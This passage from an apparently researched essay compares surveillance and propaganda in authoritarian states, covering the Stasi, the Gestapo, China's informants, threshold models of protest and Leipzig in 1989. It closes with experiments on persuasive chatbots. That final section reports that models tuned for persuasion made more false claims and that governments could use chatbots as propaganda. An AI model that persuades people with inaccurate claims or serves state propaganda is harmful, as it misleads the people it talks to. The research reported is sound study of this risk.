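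Interest in the protests could have caused some of this. But Twitter use jumped when the block began, not when the protests started, and there was no similar jump in Hong Kong, where people had even more reason to follow events. The Wikipedia evidence is weaker because the figures include readers outside China.

Visible censorship can also make the banned material itself more attractive. When some students in Chen and Yang's experiment realised in April 2016 that China had blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of the country's leaders, they spent more time reading it.

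A government that wanted to keep demand low would therefore do better to block things gradually, or before people came to depend on them. That is hardest in a crisis, when officials are in a hurry and people urgently want news. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) reports that more people got past the firewall during the pandemic, even though the government had not recently blocked a popular app.

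## Informers and secret police

Censors can monitor what people publish, but not what they say to friends or plan in private. To find that out, authoritarian governments have relied on secret police and on informers, who secretly report on others to the security service without being on its staff. East Germany built one of the densest informer networks in history, and enough of its records survive to show how it worked.

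### The Stasi's staff and informers

East Germany founded its Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, in 1950. It grew from about 2,700 employees that year to about 91,000 by October 1989, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Begleittexte zum Foliensatz* (2026), teaching notes from Germany's federal archives. In a country of 16 million, that was one employee for every 176 people. Not all of them watched their fellow citizens. About 10,000 worked in foreign espionage, and roughly a third of the staff did jobs such as administration, archiving and medical care.

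The number of informers is less certain, because the Stasi's yearly totals survive for only four years. The Bundesarchiv puts it at about 180,000 in 1989. Deutsche Welle's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports an estimate of 189,000 by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) gives 142,000 for the 1980s. Informers therefore made up about 0.9 to 1.2 percent of the population.

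The Stasi's informer network grew when the East German government felt threatened. The Stasi had perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 informers in June 1953, when a nationwide uprising took it by surprise. It then added about 10,000 a year until 1962. The total passed 200,000 in the mid-1970s, as East Germans had more contact with the West, and fell after the Stasi began dropping informers it considered ineffective.

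### From recruitment to punishment

The Stasi usually began recruiting when it wanted to know more about somewhere in particular, such as a factory or student group. An officer drew up a profile of the ideal informer and looked for people who fitted it. He collected reports on them from employers and public offices, often under a false pretext, and secretly checked the best candidate's opinions, career and family. Then he arranged to talk to the candidate, but normally waited until the second or third meeting to say that he worked for the Stasi. If all went well, the candidate wrote out a pledge by hand and chose a cover name.

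One pledge in the Bundesarchiv notes came from a sixteen-year-old schoolgirl. The authorities had imprisoned her mother, who wanted to leave the country, and put the girl in a children's home when she was nine. They later expelled the mother to West Germany. In 1980 a leaflet in Madrid named the daughter as someone East Germany was holding against her will, and the Stasi took an interest in her. Her headmaster helped arrange a secret meeting. She signed the pledge in March 1981 and later informed on other students at university.

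Most files list political conviction as the informer's motive, but the Stasi's own researchers found that this often concealed a wish for personal advantage or a fear of refusing. Historians cited by Lichter and colleagues think outright compulsion was very rare. Officers used blackmail and similar pressure more often in the 1950s and 1960s than later, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records.

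Stasi informers kept their ordinary jobs and met their officer every few weeks to hand over reports and receive new tasks. Officers also discussed informers' personal worries and gave them small bonuses. Officers added to the reports by opening mail, eavesdropping and secretly entering homes, according to the BStU, which managed the Stasi's files after reunification.

This information could send someone to prison, but the Stasi generally preferred quieter methods. Suspects lost university places, promotions or jobs, and their relatives often got into trouble too. A 1976 directive, reproduced in BStU's *Die Methoden der Stasi*, dealt with *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), the covert undermining of people and groups. Officers might spread a damaging story about a dissident with just enough truth in it for friends and colleagues to believe it. The victim might never learn that the state was responsible,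 and there was no trial for others to protest against.

The Stasi worked in secret, but people knew it was there. Lichter and colleagues quote a description of its presence as a "scratching T-shirt". This awareness helped the government because people who suspect a colleague is an informer may keep quiet even if he isn't one.

### The Gestapo and the public

The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, was much smaller than the Stasi. In 1935 it had one officer for every 25,000 people in Prussia, the largest German state, according to Mallmann's *Social Penetration and Police Action*. The Irish Times' *Careless whispers* counts 16,000 active officers in Germany at the Gestapo's peak in 1944, when the population was 66 million. That is one officer for every 4,100 people. The Stasi had about one for every 260, not counting the third of its staff who did support work.

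The Gestapo made up for its small size with tips from the public. Mallmann cites studies of four parts of Germany in which private denunciations led to 55 to 80 percent of charges for certain offences, including criticism of the regime, sexual relations between Jews and non-Jews, and listening to foreign radio. No law required people to report their neighbours. In 1939 the security chief Reinhard Heydrich dropped a plan to punish those who did not, because it might harm national solidarity. Yet denunciations peaked in 1943 and 1944, when Germany was losing the war.

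Files from three regions show that the Gestapo also depended on information from others to find Germans who befriended Polish workers. The historian Robert Gellately's figures, which the University of Oregon reproduces, include no cases that the Gestapo discovered through its own observation.

According to the Historical Association, many historians now see Nazi Germany as a "self-policing" society, partly because of Gellately's work. The label fits some offences better than others. A neighbour could hear a foreign broadcast through the wall, but was unlikely to know about a carefully hidden communist cell. The Gestapo used paid informers to get inside such groups.

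Because the Gestapo relied on the public for information, propaganda in Nazi Germany also aided surveillance. Where antisemitism was already strong, Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews, which gave the police information they lacked the staff to collect.

### China's informants and Party committees

The Chinese government has cameras and phone tracking that the Stasi lacked. But the political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2023) that China's surveillance system still depends above all on human labour. He pieced together his account of the system from yearbooks in which local governments and police bureaus describe their achievements.

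China's secret police is small. In the interview *The Sentinel State* (Kuo, 2024), Pei says the main domestic branch probably has about 100,000 agents. At the Stasi's ratio of staff to population, it would need 8.4 million. The Communist Party can manage with fewer because it spreads the work among universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees, which often pay for it themselves. Party offices called political-legal committees coordinate them at every level of government. Pei says no other dictatorship has had such a bureaucracy.

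These organisations also make it easier to find informants. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei estimates that 9.8 to 15.4 million people, or 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, belong to the most common category of informant, and that most of them are unpaid. The police recruit others separately.

China's percentage of informants is similar to East Germany's, but most of these informants seem to do milder work. Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that only about 3 percent of what they report concerns people such as dissidents or members of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. From the rest, officials learn what is happening in society and where trouble may arise. The police's own informants have more specialised tasks. In Shaanxi province, about 10 percent of them infiltrated groups such as criminal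 gangs and underground churches, 40 percent watched places such as railway stations, and the rest passed on whatever they heard.

Pei's totals are rough because he extrapolated from scattered local figures, and officials describing their own achievements may exaggerate. His sources also contain more about informants than about technology, because the details of the technology are highly classified, so they may make informants look more important than they are. The evidence that China still uses millions of people for surveillance is much stronger than the evidence that they matter more than the technology.

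### Labour, unreliable reports and unread files

Watching one person closely takes several people. Around politically sensitive dates, Chinese authorities sometimes assign a team of five to a single target. By Pei's estimate, the two main watch lists contain 7.3 to 12.7 million names, so assigning five people to each name would take between 36 and 64 million people. Most people on the lists must therefore get much less attention. Pei told the China Leadership Monitor that the system could become overwhelmed if an economic slump drove another 1 percent of the population to protest or otherwise oppose the government.

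Human watchers also tend to focus on people the authorities already suspect. Pei told Cheung that he considers this the system's biggest limitation, because it gives no warning of threats from people who have never attracted attention. The protests against COVID lockdowns in late 2022 caught the government by surprise. They also began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and police in Shanghai lost time waiting for instructions from Beijing.

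Another problem is that people inform for their own reasons. Mallmann describes Germans using the Gestapo to get rid of people they disliked. The Gestapo publicly condemned anonymous denunciations but did not automatically dismiss them. Gellately writes in *The Gestapo*, a review of a history of the organisation, that the Nazis eventually decided it was better to have too many tips than too few. That may have suited a government that cared little whether it punished innocent people, but each false report still took up an officer's time.

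The Stasi tried to avoid this problem by choosing its own informers and generally turning volunteers away. But an informer who wanted to keep his bonuses, or was afraid to stop, still had an incentive to mislead because he needed something to report. Officers also had incentives. Thomson's *Bureaucratic Politics of Authoritarian Repression*, a study of Poland's communist secret police, argues that reorganisations changed how much surveillance the service could carry out because they affected officers' chances of promotion. The size of a network may therefore reflect its officers' ambitions as well as the threats they faced.

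Even accurate reports are useless if nobody reads or connects them. About a fifth of the Stasi's informers provided logistical help, such as keeping its communications secret. If the other roughly 146,000 met their officers every three weeks, they would have held about 2.5 million meetings a year, many of which produced a written report. The Stasi also recorded some two million telephone conversations. If a remark in one town mattered because of a letter in another, an officer would have had to see both to notice.

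China has tried to solve this with "grid management", which divides neighbourhoods into units of about 1,000 people. An attendant patrols each unit and sends reports through a phone app, so higher officials can follow events as they happen. Pei told Cheung that combining this information has proved very difficult, and the attendants also have to be paid.

### What spying did to East German society

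A government that recruits informers among friends and colleagues gives people a reason to distrust one another. Lichter and colleagues (2021) measured the economic cost of this damage and how long it lasted.

Simply comparing places with many and few informers could be misleading, since the Stasi may have recruited more heavily where people were already discontented. The study instead used differences between the Stasi's district offices. East Germany's central government made nearly all decisions, but these offices chose their own methods, and some recruited far more informers than others. Two neighbouring counties with similar economies and histories could therefore have quite different numbers of informers because a district border ran between them.

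In simplified form, the researchers estimated

**Y = a + b × S + controls + error**

where Y is an outcome such as a person's income and S is the density of informers in the county where that person lived in 1989. The term a is shared by the two counties on either side of a border, so b depends only on differences between neighbours. A county might still have had more informers for some local reason, such as an active opposition group. To exclude this, the researchers used only the part of S that they could predict from the density of informers in the rest of the district.

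They then followed people in a survey from 1990 to 2010. The 2019 version of the study reports the effects of a difference of one standard deviation, which is about 14 extra informers per 10,000 people, compared with an average of 38:

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
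| Monthly income | 84 euros lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |

The loss of income is about as large as that from 0.6 fewer years of schooling. Interest in politics was lower as soon as Germany reunified, while the effects on income and unemployment appeared in the mid-1990s. This order fits the researchers' view that distrust came first and then made people worse off in a market economy. Turnout was already lower in 1990, before people could read their Stasi files, so shock at what the files revealed cannot fully explain this. Most of the effects were smaller for people born after 1973, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

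Distrust may not explain all the economic damage. Lichter and colleagues find that lower education levels account for much of it, and suggest that people who trust others less also invest less in their education. But the Stasi kept some suspects out of university, which would lower their education and income even if their trust in others did not change.

The results also depend heavily on the border comparison. In the raw data, people from counties with more informers trusted strangers slightly more. The researchers think the Stasi recruited more informers in places that were already more trusting and prosperous. That is plausible, but to remove local causes, the design relies on differences between only 14 districts, and a district with a zealous Stasi office may have been harsh in other ways too. The effect on self-employment is the least certain because it narrowly fails some stricter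 statistical tests.

The study measures how people fared after reunification, not how often they resisted before it, so it doesn't show whether the spying prevented dissent. People who distrust each other should find it harder to organise, so the distrust may have helped the government for a time, although it still fell in 1989.

### When surveillance provokes people

The main evidence that surveillance can provoke resistance comes from communist Poland, and it has weakened since its publication. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2024) corrected their 2022 study of Upper Silesia, an industrial region. The study compared the number of secret police officers in each of the region's 297 municipalities with 276 protests by the independent trade union Solidarity and its allies between 1980 and 1986. Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations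 more protest.

That could simply mean that the police sent officers where they expected trouble. To address this, Hager and Krakowski used the number of priests in a town who spied for the police to predict how many officers the town would have, and then tested whether the predicted number was related to protest. From the late 1940s the secret police pressed Catholic priests into informing, often by digging up evidence of drinking or of quarrels with a bishop. Some of these priests used what they heard in confession to help the police blackmail parishioners into informing too. The Church opposed the regime and decided where priests served, usually to fill vacancies, so whether a town had a priest whom the police could compromise was largely a matter of chance.

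This method works only if the priests affected protest 30 years later solely through surveillance, and if the police did not try harder to compromise priests in rebellious towns. The researchers found that resistance before 1949 did not predict where priests became informers, which makes such targeting less likely.

The original study reported that each extra officer raised protest by 0.154 standard deviations after accounting for differences between towns, such as wealth. But Hager and Krakowski had mistakenly left those differences out of the second step of the calculation. When they included them, the estimate fell to 0.038, with a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, so the effect could be zero or nearly as large as they first thought. They point out that the corrected model uses few observations and that their other comparisons still link officers to protest, though those comparisons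 are less able to rule out that the police were responding to unrest.

The same study found that surveillance reduced a less open form of resistance, and this result held after the correction. The government expected Poles to do unpaid "voluntary" work on some Saturdays, and many turned up but did very little. The researchers treated a low value of work per person as a sign of sabotage. In the corrected model, each extra officer reduced sabotage by 0.171 standard deviations, a larger effect than in the original model.

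Hager and Krakowski attribute the rise in protest partly to anger. In 62 testimonies by dissidents, anger was the emotion most closely associated with surveillance. However, people frightened into silence were less likely to become dissidents and leave a testimony. Another explanation is that people protested openly to prove they were not informers, since anyone might be one. One opposition group suspected a newcomer of informing and asked him to join a public hunger strike before it would accept him.

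The researchers argue that sabotage fell because protest leaders kept their members disciplined, so that the government would have no excuse for a crackdown. This is hard to reconcile with the dates, because the figures on Saturday work cover 1975 to 1979 and Solidarity did not exist until 1980. Fear of being reported seems a simpler explanation, although interviewees did not mention it.

*Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024) studied 111 non-democratic countries between 1962 and 2010 and found that the same country had less protest when it had a secret police force than when it had none. The difference was larger than the fall in protest in South Africa after its first multiparty elections in 1994.

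A government that abolishes its secret police is often new or losing control, and either could change how much people protest. Choulis and colleagues' estimate was less precise when they made comparisons only within a single regime. Their result is also compatible with the Polish one. The existence of a secret police force may deter people across a country, while extra officers in a town where people are already angry make matters worse. The two studies also measure different things. Choulis and colleagues counted only forces that used violent methods such as torture and disappearances, so their estimate includes the effects of terror as well as surveillance.

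## Whether surveillance mattered more than persuasion

On one reading of the record so far, authoritarian governments stayed in power less by making people believe in them than by making it dangerous to organise against them. Supporting this reading requires showing both that surveillance backed by punishment prevented opposition and that it prevented more opposition than propaganda did. The second claim is much harder to establish than the first, and a simple model of crowds helps to explain why.

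### A crowd of a hundred people

Whether someone joins a protest depends partly on how many others already have. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. In his example, 100 people are in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

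In general, if r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) is the share of people with thresholds of x or lower, then

**r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]**

and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r.

If the police arrest the person with threshold 1 beforehand, the first rioter still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to riot before joining, so the riot ends with one participant.

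A government could get the same result without arresting anyone. In Granovetter's example, the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. If a broadcast makes all 100 people slightly more reluctant, raising every threshold by one, nobody riots. If the broadcast cannot sway the first rioter but raises everyone else's threshold by one, only that person riots.

The model alone therefore cannot show which tool matters more, because that depends on what each one costs, whom it affects and whether the government knows who would move first.

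Police who know everyone's threshold can stop a crowd from forming with one arrest. If they arrest one person at random instead, the crowd grows until it reaches the gap he left, at about 50 people on average. They would have to arrest ten people at random to stop it at about eight people. A government without good surveillance therefore has to punish many more people than one with it, or find a method that works on everybody at once.

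Propaganda reaches almost everybody but affects people differently. Nazi radio and the 2018 film about Putin won over some of their audience and put others off. Dividing people this way can leave a regime worse off than if it had broadcast nothing. Granovetter also considered a crowd of 100 in which each person riots once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. While the thresholds are close together, only about six people riot. Once their standard deviation passes about 12.2, nearly everyone does, because enough people have low thresholds to set off the rest. A broadcast that reassured supporters and infuriated opponents could push a crowd past that point without changing the average threshold.

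The model also shows that a lack of unrest is weak evidence of effective control. Suppose that thresholds for joining a riot are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent across a city, and that each crowd is 100 random residents. Granovetter calculated that 51 percent of these crowds would produce one rioter or none, just because they happened to lack people with the lowest thresholds. A government that had done nothing to prevent riots could therefore wrongly credit its policing or propaganda for the calm.

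Real people do not follow their thresholds so exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated people who sometimes joined too early or held back too long, with thresholds drawn from Granovetter's bell curve at its tipping point. Most crowds of 100 stalled without this randomness, but with it they grew to include everyone within about 25 rounds. Crowds of 1,000 needed only about ten rounds, but groups of ten remained unpredictable.

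If that is right, arresting a few likely leaders does little against a large and angry population, because sooner or later somebody else will protest first. It should work much better against small groups. But the simulation probably makes protests start too easily. Its formula gives a person who wants 5 percent of the crowd to protest before him a 27 percent chance of protesting alone in each round, and people who risk prison are likely to be more careful.

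### Why the police cannot read thresholds

A secret police force can use thresholds only if it can discover them. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains why this is so difficult. In his model each person has a private preference x, from 0 for the government's programme to 1 for the opposition's, and has to choose a side in public. She chooses the opposition if

**F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)**

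S is the share of people she expects to side with the opposition, weighted by their influence. F and f are what she personally gains from a reputation as an opponent and as a supporter, respectively, and N is the comfort of saying something close to what she really thinks. She does not consider how the country would fare under either side, because she knows her own choice will hardly affect who wins.

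Both tools fit into this inequality. Persuasion lowers x. Surveillance and punishment lower F, and propaganda that makes the opposition look tiny lowers S. Any of these changes can lead her to praise the government, and an informer cannot tell which one did. If it was F or S, her praise is preference falsification, and her loyalty may disappear as soon as she sees a large enough crowd.

Intelligence services have failed to foresee revolutions for this reason, according to Kuran. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position to be very secure. The Soviet Union apparently agreed, since it supported him until his last few weeks in power. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when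 his French visa ran out.

In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the same theory to the Eastern European revolutions of 1989. The theory is difficult to test, partly because people can also falsify their preferences after a revolution. Many of the Shah's supporters went over to Khomeini as he gained ground, so the hostility that people express towards a fallen government is not a reliable measure of what they thought before.

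### Leipzig in 1989

East Germany had about one informer for every hundred people, and mass protest still overwhelmed its government within weeks.

In June 1953 about 500,000 people took part in an uprising in East Germany, and Soviet soldiers fired on the crowds and killed more than 100. Lohmann (1997) points out in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that mass demonstrations were then unheard of until 1989. Those 36 quiet years may not have been due to the Stasi alone, because Soviet troops stayed in the country throughout and older people remembered the shootings.

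There is better evidence that surveillance worked on small groups. In the early 1980s two pastors began holding prayers for peace every Monday at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig. People who attended could lose their careers or university places. Curry's *Before the Fall*, which draws on interviews with participants, reports that fewer than ten regulars remained by the middle of the decade. By February 1988 attendance had recovered to 600. Many of the newcomers had applied to leave the country and had already lost their jobs and friends for doing so. The authorities had little left to threaten them with, so their own punishments had helped to create people who were willing to take part even when few others did.

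By 1989 the Stasi was watching nearly 200 groups that wanted reform. Meanwhile Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had made clear that his troops would no longer rescue other communist governments. East Germans were escaping to the West through Hungary, and volunteers had caught officials falsifying local election results.

About 1,200 people gathered at the church on 4 September, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. The next Monday, police arrested almost 100 people. In the first week of October, they arrested nearly 3,500 people across the country, trying to catch anyone capable of organising a protest. They also detained the two pastors and told them to call everything off before releasing them.

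The authorities assembled 8,000 men in Leipzig for Monday 9 October 1989, including police, soldiers and Stasi officers, according to a New York Review of Books review of a history of that year. Hospitals had orders to prepare extra beds. Curry reports that the force could handle about 20,000 demonstrators, but some 70,000 marched. The police asked East Berlin for instructions, got no answer and left. A week later 150,000 people marched, and 300,000 marched the week after that. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

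The police had gone after organisers, but according to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, by Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern, no group organised the gathering in Leipzig on 9 October. Leipzigers already knew that people met at St Nicholas on Mondays, so they could turn up together without organisers for the police to arrest. Surveillance of known critics can also miss resistance from other people. Kopstein argues in *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany* that security services had thoroughly infiltrated Eastern Europe's intellectuals, but that workers were the ones who resisted over the long run.

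#### What drew people onto the streets

The marches look like Granovetter's crowd on a larger scale, but their growth does not prove that each march caused the next. News from Hungary and Moscow was probably making everyone less afraid at the same time. Lohmann, in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, emphasises what people learned, treating 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 as a cascade that made hidden information about the regime public.

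Surveying the marchers has not settled the matter either. Opp and his co-authors surveyed 1,300 Leipzigers in late 1990, and many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Lohmann objected that by then they knew they had won. Opp replied that the protesters had overestimated their chances, and that survey data are better evidence of their attitudes than her formal model is.

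That model is still useful for showing how expectations affect protest. It has ten people, any three of whom can bring down the government by protesting. With the same costs and benefits, it has two equilibria. In one, nobody protests because nobody expects others to. In the other, each person protests with a probability of 28 percent, which would topple the government more than half the time. A government can therefore lose control if people come to expect others to protest, even if they like the government no less and fear prison no less than before.

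#### What the Stasi could not do

The Stasi failed despite having extensive information about dissidents. Its informers could report what people said and which meetings they attended, but not what a cautious engineer would do when he saw 70,000 people in the street, because he probably didn't know himself.

The Stasi's information was also useful only while the authorities were willing to act on it. It had helped to shrink Leipzig's Monday prayers to fewer than ten people when the authorities could ruin careers and had Soviet military backing. To stop the protests in October 1989, they would have had to attack a sixth of the city's population without Soviet help or orders from Berlin. Bleiker (1993), in *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany*, quotes a Stasi member who said that his colleagues had been "more afraid of the people" than the people had reason to be of them.

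### Mercier's case against persuasion

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that mass persuasion almost never causes big changes in public opinion. He gave an evolutionary reason in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. If listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening. People can safely be open to what others tell them only because they check it against what they already believe and consider whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. Mercier thinks that when people make mistakes, they usually trust too little.

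In Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, Mercier argues that people show devotion to dictators out of fear, since in the worst regimes the slightest sign of discontent can mean death. Officials may have a further motive when they make extravagant claims, as one in North Korea did when he announced that Kim Jong Un could teleport. Mercier borrows a tentative explanation from the political scientist Xavier Marquez, which is that flattery is poor evidence of loyalty because everyone around a dictator has a reason to flatter him. On this account, an official who says something so absurd that the rest of society thinks he is mad becomes dependent on the dictator, and so easier to trust.

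Mercier is right about Hitler's campaign speeches, and his theory fits the evidence that propaganda often works best on people who already lean its way. But he goes too far when he tells Upworthy Science that Nazi propaganda had no effect on Germans who were not already antisemitic. The radio study suggests it pushed some of them further from antisemitism. His view also fits poorly with China's textbooks and post-genocide radio in Rwanda, both of which seem to have changed what people privately thought.

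The evolutionary argument doesn't support the stronger claim. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* points out that people did not evolve amid constant mass-media messages from competing strangers. How well modern propaganda works is therefore weak evidence about how evolution shaped human judgement, and it is hard to predict from evolution how people will respond to a state broadcaster.

Even if Mercier were entirely right, that would not show that surveillance kept governments in power. Persuasion and surveillance could both be weak, and a government might survive because the economy was growing or because an ally had stationed an army there. Small effects can also be enough, since in Granovetter's crowd, where thresholds are evenly spaced, raising each one by a point prevents a riot.

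### Dictators who use less terror

Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman, whose argument Gitmez and Sonin (2023) summarise in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, give persuasion a much larger role. They argue that twentieth-century dictators used terror on a vast scale. During Stalin's Great Terror of the late 1930s, the Soviet state executed about 700,000 people and sent 800,000 more to jails and labour camps. Modern "spin dictators", by contrast, mainly try to convince citizens that they are competent, using sophisticated propaganda, selective censorship and digital surveillance.

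A decline in violence cannot show that propaganda is powerful enough to replace most of the terror, because a government might arrest fewer people for other reasons. Everyone may already expect punishment, so that few risk it, or better surveillance may let the police make one well-chosen arrest instead of ten random ones. Guriev and Treisman's own list includes digital surveillance.

The decline can also reverse quickly. Belarus arrested more than 30,000 people in the year after the protests of summer 2020. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Russian government arrested thousands of opponents or forced them abroad, and opposition politicians received sentences of 8 to 25 years. The government also intensified its propaganda, which would be surprising if propaganda and repression were simply substitutes.

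### How punishment makes lies more useful

Gitmez and Sonin offer a model in which propaganda and repression reinforce each other. A citizen supports the leader if she thinks the probability that he is good is at least

**p − r**

where p is her aversion to supporting him and r is the punishment she expects for opposing him. State media always praise a good leader, and they praise a bad one with probability β. She knows β, so the more often they lie, the less their praise affects her.

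Take an invented citizen who starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the leader is good, and whose p is 0.6. Without punishment, praise has to raise her estimate to 60 percent. It can do that only if the media praise a bad leader no more than 29 percent of the time. If r rises to 0.2, an estimate of 40 percent is enough, and the media can praise a bad leader 64 percent of the time without losing her. If the ruler lies as often as he can get away with, the chance that she ends up supporting him is:

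| | Honest media | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 30% | 50% |
| Punishment | 30% | 75% |

Punishment adds nothing when the media are honest and 25 points when they spread propaganda. Propaganda adds 20 points without punishment and 45 with it. In a case like this, neither tool's contribution can be given as a single number, because the effect of each depends on whether the other is in use.

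In Gitmez and Sonin's model, a ruler who first gets rid of the strongest sceptics can lie more to the remaining citizens, because they are easier to convince. Gitmez and Sonin also find that the ruler gains nothing by sending different citizens different messages instead of broadcasting one to everybody.

This is a theoretical model. It assumes that citizens know exactly how biased their news is and draw the correct conclusions. It also assumes that citizens don't care what others do, so it leaves out the influence people had on each other, which made crowds in Leipzig grow so fast.

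### Comparing the evidence

No study has measured propaganda and surveillance on the same scale. The broadcasting studies mostly count votes, the school studies measure attitudes, and the studies of secret police look at protest or how people fared years later. Nobody knows how to convert the 3 percentage points that radio added to the Nazi vote in 1933, or the 8 percent persuasion rate of China's textbooks, into a number of protests prevented.

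East Germany comes closest to allowing a direct comparison of surveillance and persuasion, because the number of informers and access to West German television both varied by place. But foreign television competed with the government's propaganda, so a study of who watched it does not show what that propaganda achieved.

Researchers also tend to measure persuasion and surveillance differently. They usually estimate what a broadcast or a textbook adds in a country that already has police and prisons. They can rarely observe surveillance without punishment, because files frighten people only if someone may act on them. This makes it hard to tell how much informers contributed to the lower levels of protest in countries with violent secret police, and the corrected Polish estimate is too imprecise to help.

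Propaganda can also work through fear. Crude displays of power, for example, have made people less willing to protest. Evidence that fear mattered more than belief therefore does not always mean that surveillance mattered more than propaganda.

With those limits, the claim that surveillance mattered more than persuasion is probably true of East Germany in its last years. Its schools and broadcasters had promoted socialism for four decades, and schooling did make young people more sceptical of capitalism. But people still protested once Soviet help was gone and the police had held their fire. If the government had depended mainly on people's belief in socialism, that belief should have kept supporting it after they became less afraid.

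The claim is much less convincing for Russia before 2022. Putin seems to have been roughly as popular as he appeared in polls, and state television helped keep his supporters loyal. A ruler with that much support has fewer people to frighten, and persuasion may keep their number small.

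## AI as persuader and as source of information

Governments can use AI to influence beliefs by having it write propaganda or by controlling the chatbots people consult for information. Controlling the chatbots' answers may be more useful to an authoritarian government, because someone who asks a question is already paying attention.

### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues found that articles by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, persuaded American readers almost as well as articles from real covert foreign campaigns. Propagandists can also use newer models to argue with each reader individually.

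Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, they moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. The researchers estimate a shift of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

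These points measure how strongly people agree with a statement, and someone who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees with it. These figures therefore can't be compared with radio's effect on the Nazi vote.

Reading a short message was enough to produce much of the effect. Some participants read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking to the model. Conversations with these models were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive, respectively, than the messages, which implies that reading alone moved people by about 7 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original shift.

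The most effective instruction was to supply a lot of information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the participant, using details such as age, party and initial opinion, added just 0.43 points.

Extra training for persuasion helped more than tailoring did. The researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to recognize which replies changed people's minds, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made open models, which anyone can download, 2.3 points more persuasive. One of them, small enough to run on a laptop, then did at least as well as a version of GPT-4o. A government might therefore not need a leading model of its own, although the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o.

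The techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When instructed to use facts, a later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

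In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the American presidential election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. They report that conversations of three to five rounds changed people's preferences by more than video advertisements typically do, and that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

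By June 2026, AI had overtaken human experts at persuading people in written conversation, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

### Outside the experiment

These results may not carry over to a dictatorship's propaganda. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and it is unclear how many people would otherwise spend nine minutes discussing policy with a chatbot. Participants averaged seven exchanges when only two were required for payment, but they had already set aside time to answer questions about politics. Most of the Beijing students with free access to foreign news ignored it until researchers paid them to look at it.

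The participants also heard from only one side. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026), Truex interviewed Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who had studied China's censors together. Pan said she was less worried about AI persuasion than many people. She argued that in a real election every party will use these tools to compete for the same limited attention, so the effect on votes may not appear. Roberts was more concerned and found the evidence that AI may write more persuasively than people "a little bit worrisome", though she wondered whether readers would learn to discount it.

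Pan's argument about competition is stronger for democracies than for dictatorships. A government that can keep its opponents' chatbots off the market doesn't have to worry that their arguments will cancel out its own, just as the Nazis had the radio to themselves in March 1933. Her argument about attention applies to both.

People would also trust a dictatorship less than a team of researchers. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and many changed their minds anyway, so knowing a speaker's aim doesn't make people immune to persuasion. But they had no reason to fear that the chatbot's owner would arrest them, as people living under a dictatorship might.

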